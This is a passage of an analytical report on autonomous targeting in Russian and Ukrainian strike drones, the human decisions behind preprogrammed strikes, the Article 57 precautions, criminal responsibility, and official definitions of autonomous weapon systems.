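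The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone, usually said to have a range of a few tens of kilometres. On 3 July 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russia had begun using an autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian outlet DSnews. On 6 July one of these drones was flying towards a petrol station in the city when it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

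The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Kateryna Bondar, co-author of CSIS's study of the Geran, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

#### What investigators found

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the most detailed of the summaries, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no operator chose the final target. The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. The drones contained Jetson Orin computers with unencrypted memory, so the investigators could examine the data.

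The investigators found terrain images there, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also found code that, according to them, showed which kinds of object the drone's developers had trained it to recognise and attack. These reportedly included propane tanks.

The investigators inferred from this that the attack had two stages. First, a person programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. When the drone gets close, its software searches for a type of object it can recognize, such as a tank, and steers the drone toward it.

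Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, forensic specialists and drone experts, who have an interest in the conclusion. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". But reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Jetson in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own but denied selling them in Russia. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, so readers have to rely on the investigators' account of that drone.

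#### Does this prove that the software chose?

There is strong evidence that no operator controlled the drone. Without an antenna, the drone could not have received commands by radio. An operator could in principle have used an optical cable, as some short-range drones do, but investigators would probably have noticed the spool. The radio silence also suggests that there was no operator, but it is weaker evidence because the Ukrainian receivers may have missed a signal.

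Stored coordinates are harder to rule out. A drone with terrain images can navigate to a fixed point with no operator and no target selection, and from the ground that attack would look much the same as the one the investigators describe. Only the recognition code distinguishes the two. Because the drone has no antenna for sending pictures, code that highlights objects for an operator would be pointless. Fitting such a drone with a more expensive computer and a list of things to attack would make little sense unless the software was going to act on what it recognised.

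That makes it likely that these Molniyas can choose an object to attack and that Russia launched them to do so. The case is grade 3 rather than grade 4 because nobody has published a log of the fatal drone's software detecting a tank and steering towards it, and the drone may have hit the wall before it picked a target. The evidence that no operator was controlling the drone is unusually good.

How much the software chose also matters. People had picked the petrol station, and the software is thought to have picked only the object within it. That resembles the final aim correction of a cruise missile, except that the missile looks for one particular target. If the Molniya's code describes propane tanks in general, the drone can pick any tank its camera sees, which is arrangement 5 over a very small area. People decided to attack a petrol station in a populated city, and that decision created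 most of the danger to civilians.

The three deaths are also weak evidence of how well the software recognises things. The aircraft failed to clear a building, which could just as easily have happened to a drone with fixed coordinates. As far as anyone knows, the software did not mistake a person or a house for a tank. It may have contributed by steering towards a tank on a path that the building blocked, but the published accounts don't establish this.

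#### What the case shows about long-range drones

The strike shows that Russia was willing to send drones with this software into an inhabited city while it was still testing them. Ukrainian officials date the trials in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026. Size and cost would not prevent Russia from putting the same Jetson computer on a Geran, which can carry a 90-kilogram warhead. The Jetson costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a much smaller aircraft. Molfar and AIN report that the Molniya, the Geran-4 and the Geran-5 already share the Susanin navigation module, and they could share targeting parts in the same way.

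Evidence about the Molniya does not show that any Geran carries the recognition software. The Molniya flies tens of kilometres, while Ukrainian intelligence gives the Geran-5 K5-K a range of 1,000 kilometres. The K5-K's cruising speed exceeds 450 kilometres per hour, or 125 metres per second, so software that first recognised a tank from a kilometre away would have less than eight seconds to select it and steer towards it. In a dive at the reported maximum of 1,000 kilometres per hour, it would have less than four. Recognising the tank from further away would allow more time, but the software would have a smaller and less distinct image to work with.

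Russia may not need software to choose the target on most long-range flights, since Susanin is supposed to bring a drone to within metres of a fixed target. It has the most reason to let software choose when targets move or hide beyond the reach of its mesh network. That is a reason to expect a Geran that selects its own targets, but it is not evidence that one exists.

### Ukraine's drones

The same tests apply to Ukraine, which also has reasons to boast about its technology and to be discreet about how it uses it. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. The article also says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with Meduza's report that machine vision is already widely used in this war to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen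 it, so the ban may be narrower than the article suggests.

For the drones that fly hundreds of kilometres into Russia, such as the Liutyi and the FP-1, "machine vision" seems to mean navigation. In April 2024 CNN quoted a source close to the Ukrainian drone programme who credited artificial intelligence with keeping the drones accurate under jamming. The source said that each aircraft carried satellite and terrain data, and that people set its flight plan in advance. The refinery strikes fit this description, since engineers pick the piece of equipment to hit before takeoff. No maker or official appears to have claimed that these drones choose a refinery, or a part of one, by themselves. The FP-2s that hit a moving train in Crimea must have used an operator or some kind of sensor, but they could have hit it by following a train that a person had picked.

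In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that the country's forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza, which relays the statement, reports no known deaths from these tests. Fedorov's claim deserves more weight than a sales pitch because he was in a position to know and because it is awkward for a government that denies fielding such weapons.

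Fedorov isn't a neutral source, though. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in September he launched a venture that combines investment, production and research and aims to replace people on the battlefield.

His statement doesn't identify the drones. The nearest part of Crimea is about 70 kilometres from Ukrainian-held land, further than most small front-line drones can fly unless a boat or a larger aircraft carries them part of the way. The tests may therefore involve intermediate-range drones, but this is a guess based on the distance. The claim stays at grade 1 because no wreckage, code or footage has been published.

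An older Ukrainian claim concerns short-range drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said in June 2026 that about ten drones had once cut their own communications near Chasiv Yar, a front-line town, and used onboard software to find and kill Russian soldiers. The operators called this "Terminator mode". The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account.

The supporting evidence is thin. According to InternetUA, which relays a New Scientist article, people later found destroyed vehicles and dead soldiers in the area where the drones had been working. But the town was under constant attack, so artillery or ordinary piloted drones could have caused both. The reported dates are also inconsistent. Small Wars Journal puts the test around the middle of 2024. InternetUA likewise says it took place about two years before the article, but also places it during the Ukrainian counter-offensive,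 which was in 2023.

Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that would sell such drones, which is a reason for caution, but the test he describes is not far-fetched. The technology existed, and drones that have lost their link are an obvious use for it. If the test happened, it went further than the strike in Zaporizhzhia, because the drones searched an area for soldiers and vehicles instead of attacking a particular site that people had picked.

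The grades in the table apply only to the evidence that a weapon chooses its own target. A system can have a low grade even when there is very good evidence that it does something else. Susanin has a low grade, for example, but Russian and Ukrainian sources agree that the module is for navigation.

| Weapon | Arrangement reached, on public evidence | Best evidence that it chooses its own target |
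|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 "MS001" | 1, or 3 if an operator used its link | Grade 2: a Ukrainian general listed an Nvidia computer |
| Geran-4 and Geran-5 with Susanin | 1; a mesh modem may allow 3 | Grade 1: general claims, while the known parts suit navigation |
| Geran-4 Seeker | Probably 4 | Grade 1: a press description of "autonomous targeting" |
| Geran that homes on radar | None documented | None |
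| S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile | Not established | Grade 2: an Nvidia computer |
| V2U | Possibly 5 | Grade 2: an official claim and an Nvidia computer |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Probably 5, at a place that people chose | Grade 3: readable recognition code, and no antenna for an operator |
| Ukraine's Liutyi and FP-1 | 1 | None; the known claims concern navigation |
| Ukrainian drones under test in Crimea | Possibly 5 | Grade 1: a former defence minister's statement |
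| Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" | Possibly 5 | Grade 1: a developer's account |

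## Where does human judgment enter each strike?

People make decisions in every strike described so far. Even in Zaporizhzhia, where software probably picked the object to hit, people had chosen the petrol station. The five arrangements differ in which decisions people make and how long before impact they make them.

### One strike, decision by decision

Suppose a force wants to attack a fuel depot on the edge of a town, 900 kilometres from its launch site. The depot and the times are invented, but any planned attack involves much the same decisions.

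One afternoon, a satellite photographs army tanker trucks filling up at a fuel depot, and an officer proposes the depot as a target for that night. Someone then has to check whether it is a military target. The photograph is good evidence that the army uses the depot, but local ambulances may fill up there too.

Planners next estimate the harm to civilians. They need to know who lives nearby, how far burning fuel could spread, and what the drone would hit if it missed by 100 metres. The answers affect when they strike and which weapon they use. At three in the morning, the offices next door would be empty, but the families across the road would be at home. A smaller warhead would put those families in less danger but might fail to destroy the fuel tanks.

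A crew then loads the plan. This takes no new judgment about the target, but a mistake here can be serious. Changing the third decimal of a latitude by one moves the point of impact by about 110 metres, and changing the second by one moves it by more than a kilometre. The crew launches the drone at 10 p.m., and it arrives at about 2:52 a.m. If the drone has no link, launch is the last moment anyone can stop it.

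The table shows who makes each decision under each arrangement.

| Decision | 1. Fixed target, fixed route | 2. Fixed target, changeable route | 3. Person changes or picks the target | 4. Person picks, drone follows | 5. Drone picks by target profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Person, before launch | Person, before launch | Person, before launch or in flight | Person, at lock-on | Person chooses a type and an area; software chooses the object |
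| Checking that it is military | Person, before launch | Person, before launch | Person, who can check again in flight | Person, until lock-on | Person for the type; nobody for the object |
| Estimating civilian harm | Person, before launch | Person, before launch | Person, who can revise the estimate in flight | Person, until lock-on | Person for the area as a whole; nobody for the place of impact |
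| Picking the time and weapon | Person | Person, though a detour may delay impact | Person | Person | Person picks the weapon and the period of the search; software picks the moment |
| Loading the plan | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Launching | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Changing or stopping the attack in flight | Nobody | Person or software can change only the route | Person, while the link holds | Person until lock-on, and afterwards only if the drone still accepts commands | Nobody, unless a person supervises over a working link |

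"Person" in the table means that a person can make the decision, whether well or badly. A later decision uses fresher information, but the person usually has less time to think. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) cites a Human Rights Watch study of the American air war in Iraq in 2003, which found that estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance. For targets that appeared suddenly, the study found that there was too little time for a precise estimate and that the bombing was often disproportionate. An operator who redirects a drone in flight faces the same problem.

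### What Article 57 requires

The main legal rules for these decisions are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the article's main precautions binding on all states as customary law.

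Article 57 requires an attacker to:

- take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including movements before any fighting starts;
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as feasible;
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage;
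- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive;
- warn civilians in advance of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, when several would bring a similar military advantage.

An object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The fuel depot could meet both conditions because the army uses it, even if ambulances also fill up there, but planners would then have to count the ambulances' lost fuel as civilian harm.

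Most of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For a drone in arrangement 1, those people make their decisions at a desk, hours before impact. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in a personal capacity, explains that the duty to verify requires them to use the best means reasonably available, though they don't have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. If they are in doubt, they must get more information. Bombing on the mere suspicion that a target is military is a violation, even if the target turns out to be military.

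The duty to choose methods carefully applies to the timing and direction of an attack as well as its accuracy. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries at times when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots attacked bridges in towns from an angle chosen so that stray bombs would fall in the river. Drone planners can make similar choices, since they set the time of arrival and the direction of approach.

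The last duty in the list matters for attacks on infrastructure. In Quéguiner's example, an attacker could cut communications by bombing a telephone exchange or by cutting transmission lines far from any town. If the military advantage is similar, the attacker must cut the lines. A planner who wants to stop the power supply to an arms factory may have the same kind of choice between a substation in a city and a line in open country.

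These detailed rules cover attacks on targets on land, including attacks from the air. For operations at sea, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", though Quéguiner writes that customary law certainly requires more detailed ones. The drone strikes on merchant ships in the Black Sea therefore come under a less detailed treaty rule than strikes on the ports.

### How quickly a judgment goes stale

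A drone that flies 900 kilometres at 185 kilometres per hour, about the speed of a Shahed-136, takes about 4.9 hours. In arrangement 1, nobody can use anything learned during the flight.

The gap that matters is longer than the flight, because it starts when someone last observed the target. The satellite photographed the fuel depot at 2 p.m., and the drone arrived nearly 13 hours later, after a flight of less than 5 hours. If someone had checked the depot again at 9:45 p.m., just before launch, the gap would have shrunk to about 5 hours without any new equipment on the drone.

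The law calls for that second check where feasible. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information to confirm that the nature of the target hasn't changed. The last check before launch matters more with a slow drone, because no one can make up for a missed check later.

How much can change in 4.9 hours depends on the target.

| Target | Is it still at the coordinates on arrival? | What else may have changed |
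|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | Almost certainly | Repair crews may have arrived; a power cut may have become more dangerous |
| Parked military aircraft | Perhaps not, since it can take off within minutes | Another aircraft may be in its place |
| Moving train | No; at 60 kilometres per hour it has gone about 290 kilometres | A different train, perhaps with passengers, may be there |

The transformer is the easiest case for arrangement 1. It can't move, and the customers it supplies rarely change overnight, so if it was a lawful target at launch, it very probably still is when the drone arrives. The expected harm to civilians can change faster, for example if the temperature drops sharply or another strike has already cut off the neighbouring district.

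The judgment that a parked bomber is military stays valid, but the bomber may move before the drone arrives. If it has moved, the drone will usually hit an empty parking stand at a purely military airfield. At an airport that civilians also use, an airliner may be parked there instead.

A judgment made at launch about a moving train's position is useless within minutes. The attacker can still target a section of track, but can't choose which train will be on it. If a train is standing in a yard overnight, the planner may correctly predict its location from a timetable, as the Ukrainians hoped to be right about the railway wagons at Kotluban. Attacking a particular moving train requires a decision or a sensor reading much closer to impact.

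An outdated judgment is therefore a real danger mostly for targets that long-range drones in arrangement 1 are badly suited to attack. Their most common targets are fixed, and a judgment about a fixed target can be wrong from the start even if nothing changes during the flight.

### Can anyone cancel a drone that cannot be recalled?

Article 57 does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. Quéguiner reads this duty as binding everyone involved, from the planners to the soldier who fires, and especially anyone who learns something during the operation that the planners didn't know. If a tank driver about to fire on a bridge sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it, the driver has to hold fire while they leave or ask for confirmation of the order.

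The duty can also apply after launch. NATO described a case from its 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia in which a pilot released a guided weapon at a radar, then noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly. An operator with a working link to a drone is in the same position and has the same duty.

A basic Geran-2 has no equivalent of the pilot or the tank driver. The people who could have stopped the attack are hundreds of kilometres away and can no longer do so, and the drone cannot detect the church. Quéguiner concludes that instructions given before an attack can never be final, because the soldier carrying them out may discover that they were mistaken, but for a drone in arrangement 1 they are final in practice.

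Drones that can't be recalled after launch aren't necessarily unlawful. Artillery shells and many missiles can't be recalled either, and a rule about cancelling attacks can hardly require what is physically impossible. But a shell lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time to learn anything new. During a five-hour drone flight, a school can fill with evacuees and the people who launched the drone can find out.

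The duty still matters in practice because crews launch drones at intervals and can hold back the later ones if they learn something after the first has gone. NATO did something similar on 14 April 1999, after its pilots had attacked what they took for a military convoy. Planners began to doubt that the Yugoslav army would travel in so large a group, so they suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. They called off the remaining attacks after learning that there were civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts but could still be liable for not having had them earlier.

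Planners also know before launch that they won't be able to cancel the strike, and they should take that into account when choosing the weapon. Legal writers disagree about whether the law requires planners to choose a drone with a link. According to Quéguiner, most leave the choice of weapon to the attacker, provided that the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that a state doesn't have to buy the most precise weapons but must use those it already has when this is practically possible and would spare civilians.

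That argument is about precision, but it can be extended to links. A force with both kinds of drone should then send the linked one against a target whose surroundings may change, such as a depot beside a road that refugees use. The link would matter less for an isolated transformer. "Practically possible" would still be a serious limit, since Russia has few pilots and its links don't reach everywhere.

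One objection is that if a working camera creates a duty to call off attacks, an army can avoid the duty by leaving the camera out. Quéguiner answers a similar objection, that a duty to use precise weapons would discourage states from developing them, by pointing out that armies want precision mainly for military reasons. The same is true of cameras and radio links. Russia put them on its drones, even though this made it harder to claim it didn't know what it was hitting, because they let the drones hit targets they couldn't hit by following a stored route. An army that already has cameras could still choose not to look through them, but the duty to verify targets limits how far it can lawfully do so.

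### Is a fixed-coordinate strike fully a human decision?

There is a simple case that human judgment enters a preprogrammed strike when a person chooses the location. Nothing the drone senses can change that choice, so a wrong strike results from what people knew or intended, or from a navigation failure. The same is true of a cruise missile with fixed coordinates. Bode and Watts's classification of the Shahed fits this view. They call it a "direct attack munition" and leave it out of their catalogue of loitering munitions because it isn't designed to loiter.

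Some doubt that this settles the matter because they question the quality of the decision. Russia launches hundreds of drones in a night. If an officer approves a long list of targets in a few minutes, the officer has formally chosen every target without thinking about any of them, and the decision is human in name only.

#### How many decisions does a large attack need?

The number of drones is a poor guide to the number of decisions. Suppose five planners each work for eight hours on an attack with 300 drones. If every drone had its own target, they could spend an average of 8 minutes on each target.

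But about half of the drones arriving over Ukraine are decoys, and Bode and Watts report that Russia usually launched Shaheds in groups of ten. If 150 armed drones attack in groups of ten and each group shares a target, the planners have only 15 targets to consider and can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each. The staffing and the shared targets are assumptions, but the calculation shows that launching hundreds of drones doesn't by itself make careful decisions impossible. Russia also has several days between its large attacks, which could give its planners more time.

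Reusing a list of targets may be a bigger problem. Planners can check a substation once and attack it many times. This is efficient, and harmless if the check was sound and someone repeats it before each attack. But a mistaken entry can lead to repeated wrongful strikes, and an officer who picks targets from the list may assume that somebody else has verified them. Little has been reported publicly about how Russia or Ukraine compile such lists, so this danger is plausible but not established.

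#### Trusting the machine's advice

Software could also produce a target list. Bode and Watts warn, in an ICRC blog post about their report, that people under stress may trust a machine's outputs uncritically. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, supports this concern. Bode and Watts add that an operator may know too little about the situation to doubt a suggested target.

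Most loitering munitions, according to their makers, attack only when a person authorises it. That authorisation may involve little. Bode and Watts quote an official from the manufacturer of the SkyStriker, an Israeli munition, who described the process as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". The manufacturer also says that an operator can abort until two seconds before impact. The operator can therefore refuse a bad target, but may never see a reason to do so if the software supplies most of what the operator knows.

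A planner working from a software-generated target list could make the same mistake, but the planner has hours to compare a suggested target with other evidence, while the operator of a loitering munition may have seconds. That advantage disappears if commanders use the software mainly to approve more targets in the same time.

Bode and Watts conclude that sensor-based targeting may make human control over specific decisions "more nominal than meaningful". This conclusion doesn't apply directly to the basic Geran-2, because they were writing about weapons whose exact target is unclear at launch. One of their worries is the time between a person's judgment and the use of force. The anti-personnel munitions they studied can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, and a 900-kilometre Geran-2 flight is near the top of that range. A delay that long can leave the decision to strike out of date,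 but it doesn't make human control nominal, because the person who launched the drone knew exactly where it would go.

A fresh check before launch, or a data link to the drone, helps when the decision to strike is out of date. Neither helps much when human approval is only nominal, since an officer who barely reads the first report is unlikely to study the second. Fixing that requires fewer targets, or more people and time to examine each one.

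Bode and Watts want states to preserve real-time, direct human assessment of each specific targeting decision for loitering munitions and other weapons that use autonomous technology. This standard makes more sense for weapons that choose among objects than for all weapons. A basic Geran-2 would fail it because nobody assesses the target in real time, but so would a cruise missile with fixed coordinates. For a fixed target, a careful assessment shortly before launch can serve nearly the same purpose.

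#### Control or command?

Other writers think "meaningful human control" is the wrong goal. Hepworth and colleagues call it "a limiting concept" because they think it assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage every detail. They note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has switched to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

One proposal is "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, the way many Western armies lead their soldiers. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result to achieve and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. For example, a commander might order a unit to stop fuel from reaching the front and let the unit choose whether to attack the depot, the pipeline or the road.

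This matters little for a drone in arrangement 1, which has no discretion, but much more for one in arrangement 5. If general instructions are enough, a commander who sets a target profile, an area and a time limit has exercised proper command, even though nobody looked at the vehicle the drone destroyed.

The comparison with soldiers is weakest at that point. Mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose of their orders and can notice when following them would be wrong. A soldier sent to destroy fuel lorries will probably recognise a lorry full of children without any instruction about children. Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this by rating several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. Their proposal may suit machines that carry supplies or scout ahead, but it doesn't justify doing without a human judgment about the object a drone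 will blow up.

In fixed-coordinate strikes, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. An officer who approves 300 targets without reading the list has made a human decision, and a very bad one. Calling the decision nominal is a fair criticism of the officer, but it doesn't mean the drones made it. Blaming the drones would give commanders an excuse for their haste, even though attacking on mere suspicion is already a violation.

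### Deliberate attacks on the power grid

The attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply show how much harm people can do with weapons that don't choose their own targets. A transformer stays in place, so a judgment made at launch is likely to still hold when the drone arrives, and outdated information can explain few of these strikes.

In October 2026, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, an investigative body appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on the campaign. It concluded that Russian authorities had committed crimes against humanity and the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects (summarised in *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure*, 2026).

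The Commission relied on the accounts of 255 people in nine regions who had lived through the winter of 2025–26, and on Ukrainian authorities, doctors and non-governmental organisations. Temperatures fell to minus 21 degrees, and millions of people went without heating, electricity, water or gas for long periods. The Commission found that the commanders who ordered the attacks knew that civilians in large cities could not do without the heating plants, especially in winter. It also found a state policy of depriving civilians of energy and causing suffering.

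The findings cover waves of "hundreds of drones and missiles at a time". The Commission doesn't name a drone type, but the Geran family makes up most of the drones that Russia sends against targets far from the front.

Russia says that the grid is a legitimate military target and that it does not attack civilians or civilian infrastructure, according to The Star's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov* (2024). Some of the grid may well be a military target, since arms factories and railways need electricity. The Commission rejected Russia's claim after considering how widespread the attacks were, their effects on the population over time, and the civilian use of some facilities, as quoted in deHahn's *Russia 'committed war crimes' making civilians suffer in Ukraine, UN inquiry says* (2026). It concluded that the facilities "included objects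 that were not military objectives, but civilian", so others may have been military.

The Commission also examined Ukrainian attacks on energy infrastructure in Russia and occupied Ukraine. It could not investigate their effects further because Russia did not grant access or answer requests for information. The lack of similar findings about Ukraine's refinery strikes is therefore not evidence that all of them were lawful.

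#### Do the International Criminal Court's warrants cover drones?

In 2024, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over attacks on Ukraine's grid between 10 October 2022 and at least 9 March 2023. In March it named Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's Long-Range Aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June it added Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister at the time of the attacks, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff.

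The public documents don't establish that the warrants cover drones. The ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), the press release on the June warrants, refers to "missile strikes" against power plants and substations. Amnesty International's *Russia/Ukraine* quotes the same words from the March press release. In *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*, the court's prosecutor spoke more broadly of attacks and strikes and named no weapon. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, reported that the strikes behind the June warrants used cruise missiles, including the Kalibr and the Kh-101.

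Kobylash's bombers and Sokolov's ships both launch cruise missiles, which also suggests that the cases are mainly about missiles. But Russia was also sending Shaheds against substations in the same months, and Shoigu and Gerasimov were responsible for the forces that launched both the missiles and the drones. The full warrants are secret, so it is unclear how far the cases concern drone strikes.

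The court's reasoning would apply equally to drones. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects. For any installations that may have been military targets, they found that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Both findings concern what people chose to attack and what they expected to happen, so they don't depend on whether a missile or a propeller drone carried the warhead.

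The standard for an arrest warrant, "reasonable grounds to believe", is much lower than the standard for a conviction, and a commission of inquiry can't convict anyone. Still, the judges and the investigators examined different winters and both saw a deliberate state policy.

More human control during the flight does not necessarily protect civilians. In 2025 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian units under a centralised command had intentionally attacked civilians with short-range drones along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro. Those drones are a separate class of weapon, but their operators can normally see whom they are about to hit.

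### Who is responsible for a preprogrammed strike?

Under the warrants, a commander may be criminally responsible for committing the crime jointly with others or through them, for ordering it, or for failing to exercise proper control over the forces that committed it. None of these requires the commander to have steered a weapon or been able to recall one, so a drone's long unattended flight doesn't remove the commander's responsibility. A general who orders an attack on a civilian heating plant has already made the criminal decision before the drone is launched.

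Responsibility is harder to assign lower down. Quéguiner describes a chain in which each link has its own level of liability. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information. Planners can't be expected to have seen the target, but they are responsible for a wrong decision if they had reliable information and misused it through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. In the fuel depot example, an analyst who mistook fire engines for army tankers would be at fault for that error. If the planner had read in the report that the depot was civilian and approved the attack anyway, the planner would be at fault for the attack.

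The size of an attack complicates the estimate of civilian harm. Destroying one bridge over a river may bring no military advantage if the enemy can use the next one, while destroying all of them may stop an army. Lawyers therefore assess proportionality for the operation as a whole, and some conclude that only those who gave the orders can be criminally responsible for misjudging it. The crew that launches the 40th drone of the night can't know whether the whole attack is proportionate. But assessing the whole operation also means adding up its civilian harm, so a commander can't defend the loss of heating in an entire city by pointing out that each drone damaged only one transformer.

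Quéguiner accepts that soldiers can't stop to debate proportionality during a battle, but rejects the idea that they can always leave the matter to their superiors. The duty to cancel exists because the orders may rest on a mistake. A launch crew that receives only a file of coordinates can seldom discover one. An army that keeps its crews ignorant loses a chance to catch errors, and its planners carry more of the responsibility for them. But if a crew member checks the last waypoint on a map and recognises the children's hospital where a cousin works, that person has to stop the launch and report it, because the planners may have missed it.

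## Do these drones meet existing definitions of an autonomous weapon system?

A basic Geran-2 isn't an autonomous weapon system under any of the main official definitions, because it never selects a target. A drone in arrangement 5, which picks its own target, meets the American and Red Cross definitions and normally meets the one a UN expert group agreed on in September 2026. It would probably not meet two narrower definitions that Britain and China have put forward. Several kinds of drone fall between these two, and changing a software setting could change their category.

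### American, Red Cross and narrower definitions

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets" with no more action from an operator. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count, provided they can choose and attack targets when the operator does nothing.

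The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In a submission to the UN, the United States likewise said it looks at what people use the machine to do, since technical criteria would soon be out of date.

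A basic Geran-2 fits the semi-autonomous category if the planner who stored its coordinates counts as its operator. The directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, and a planner may never touch the drone. If the planner isn't an operator, the Geran-2 is neither semi-autonomous nor autonomous, because it still can't select targets.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses almost the same core wording, a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, but adds that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force, based on a generalised target profile. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Mines, some loitering munitions and some ship defence guns meet this definition, and the technology can be rudimentary.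 Autonomous navigation, or "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined, is not enough to meet it.

A Geran-2's satellite receiver is arguably also a sensor, and its readings trigger the final dive. But those readings show only where the drone is, and the drone has no target profile to compare them with.

Britain's 2017 doctrine used a much stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also declared that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain designed the definition to make this declaration possible. Britain replaced the document in 2022 with a less strict one.

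China's definition was narrower still. In 2018 it told the UN expert group that a lethal autonomous weapon should have at least five features:

- a payload able to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started;
- a readiness to kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- an ability to learn from its surroundings and develop beyond what people expect.

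Hardly any army would want such a weapon. Lundgren and Wood criticise a scholarly definition that also includes learning after deployment, because a weapon that changes its own behaviour could not pass the legal tests for new weapons. A state that defines autonomous weapons this way can support banning them without giving up anything it plans to build.

### Paragraph 25 of the UN report

The UN group had no agreed definition for most of its existence. It adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported the agreement.

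Lundgren and Wood quote the paragraph as covering systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without the intervention of "a human being operating the system". The engagement must be of a kind that results in loss of life.

Delegates had argued for years about which verbs to use and how to join them. A November 2024 draft, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. A May 2025 draft dropped "identify", on the understanding that selecting a target includes identifying it. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), restored "identify" and joined all three verbs with "and".

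The choice matters because, if the definition requires a weapon to do all three things alone, a weapon can fall outside it when a person does one of them. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study by an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, reports that some delegations feared a weapon would be exempt even if a human merely rubber-stamped the machine's proposals. Others feared that a looser definition would cover missiles that armies already use lawfully.

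#### A category or a specific group?

The negotiators dealt with human involvement through an inclusion and an exclusion in subparagraph (a). Under the inclusion, a weapon can still be autonomous even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Without this rule, the Harpy would fall outside the definition, because people choose the radar frequencies it seeks. The exclusion, which the group first added to its draft in March 2026, removes a system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.

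Hours before the adoption, the group's Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how he understood these words. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them.

The Chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they determine only a category, and the system decides which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

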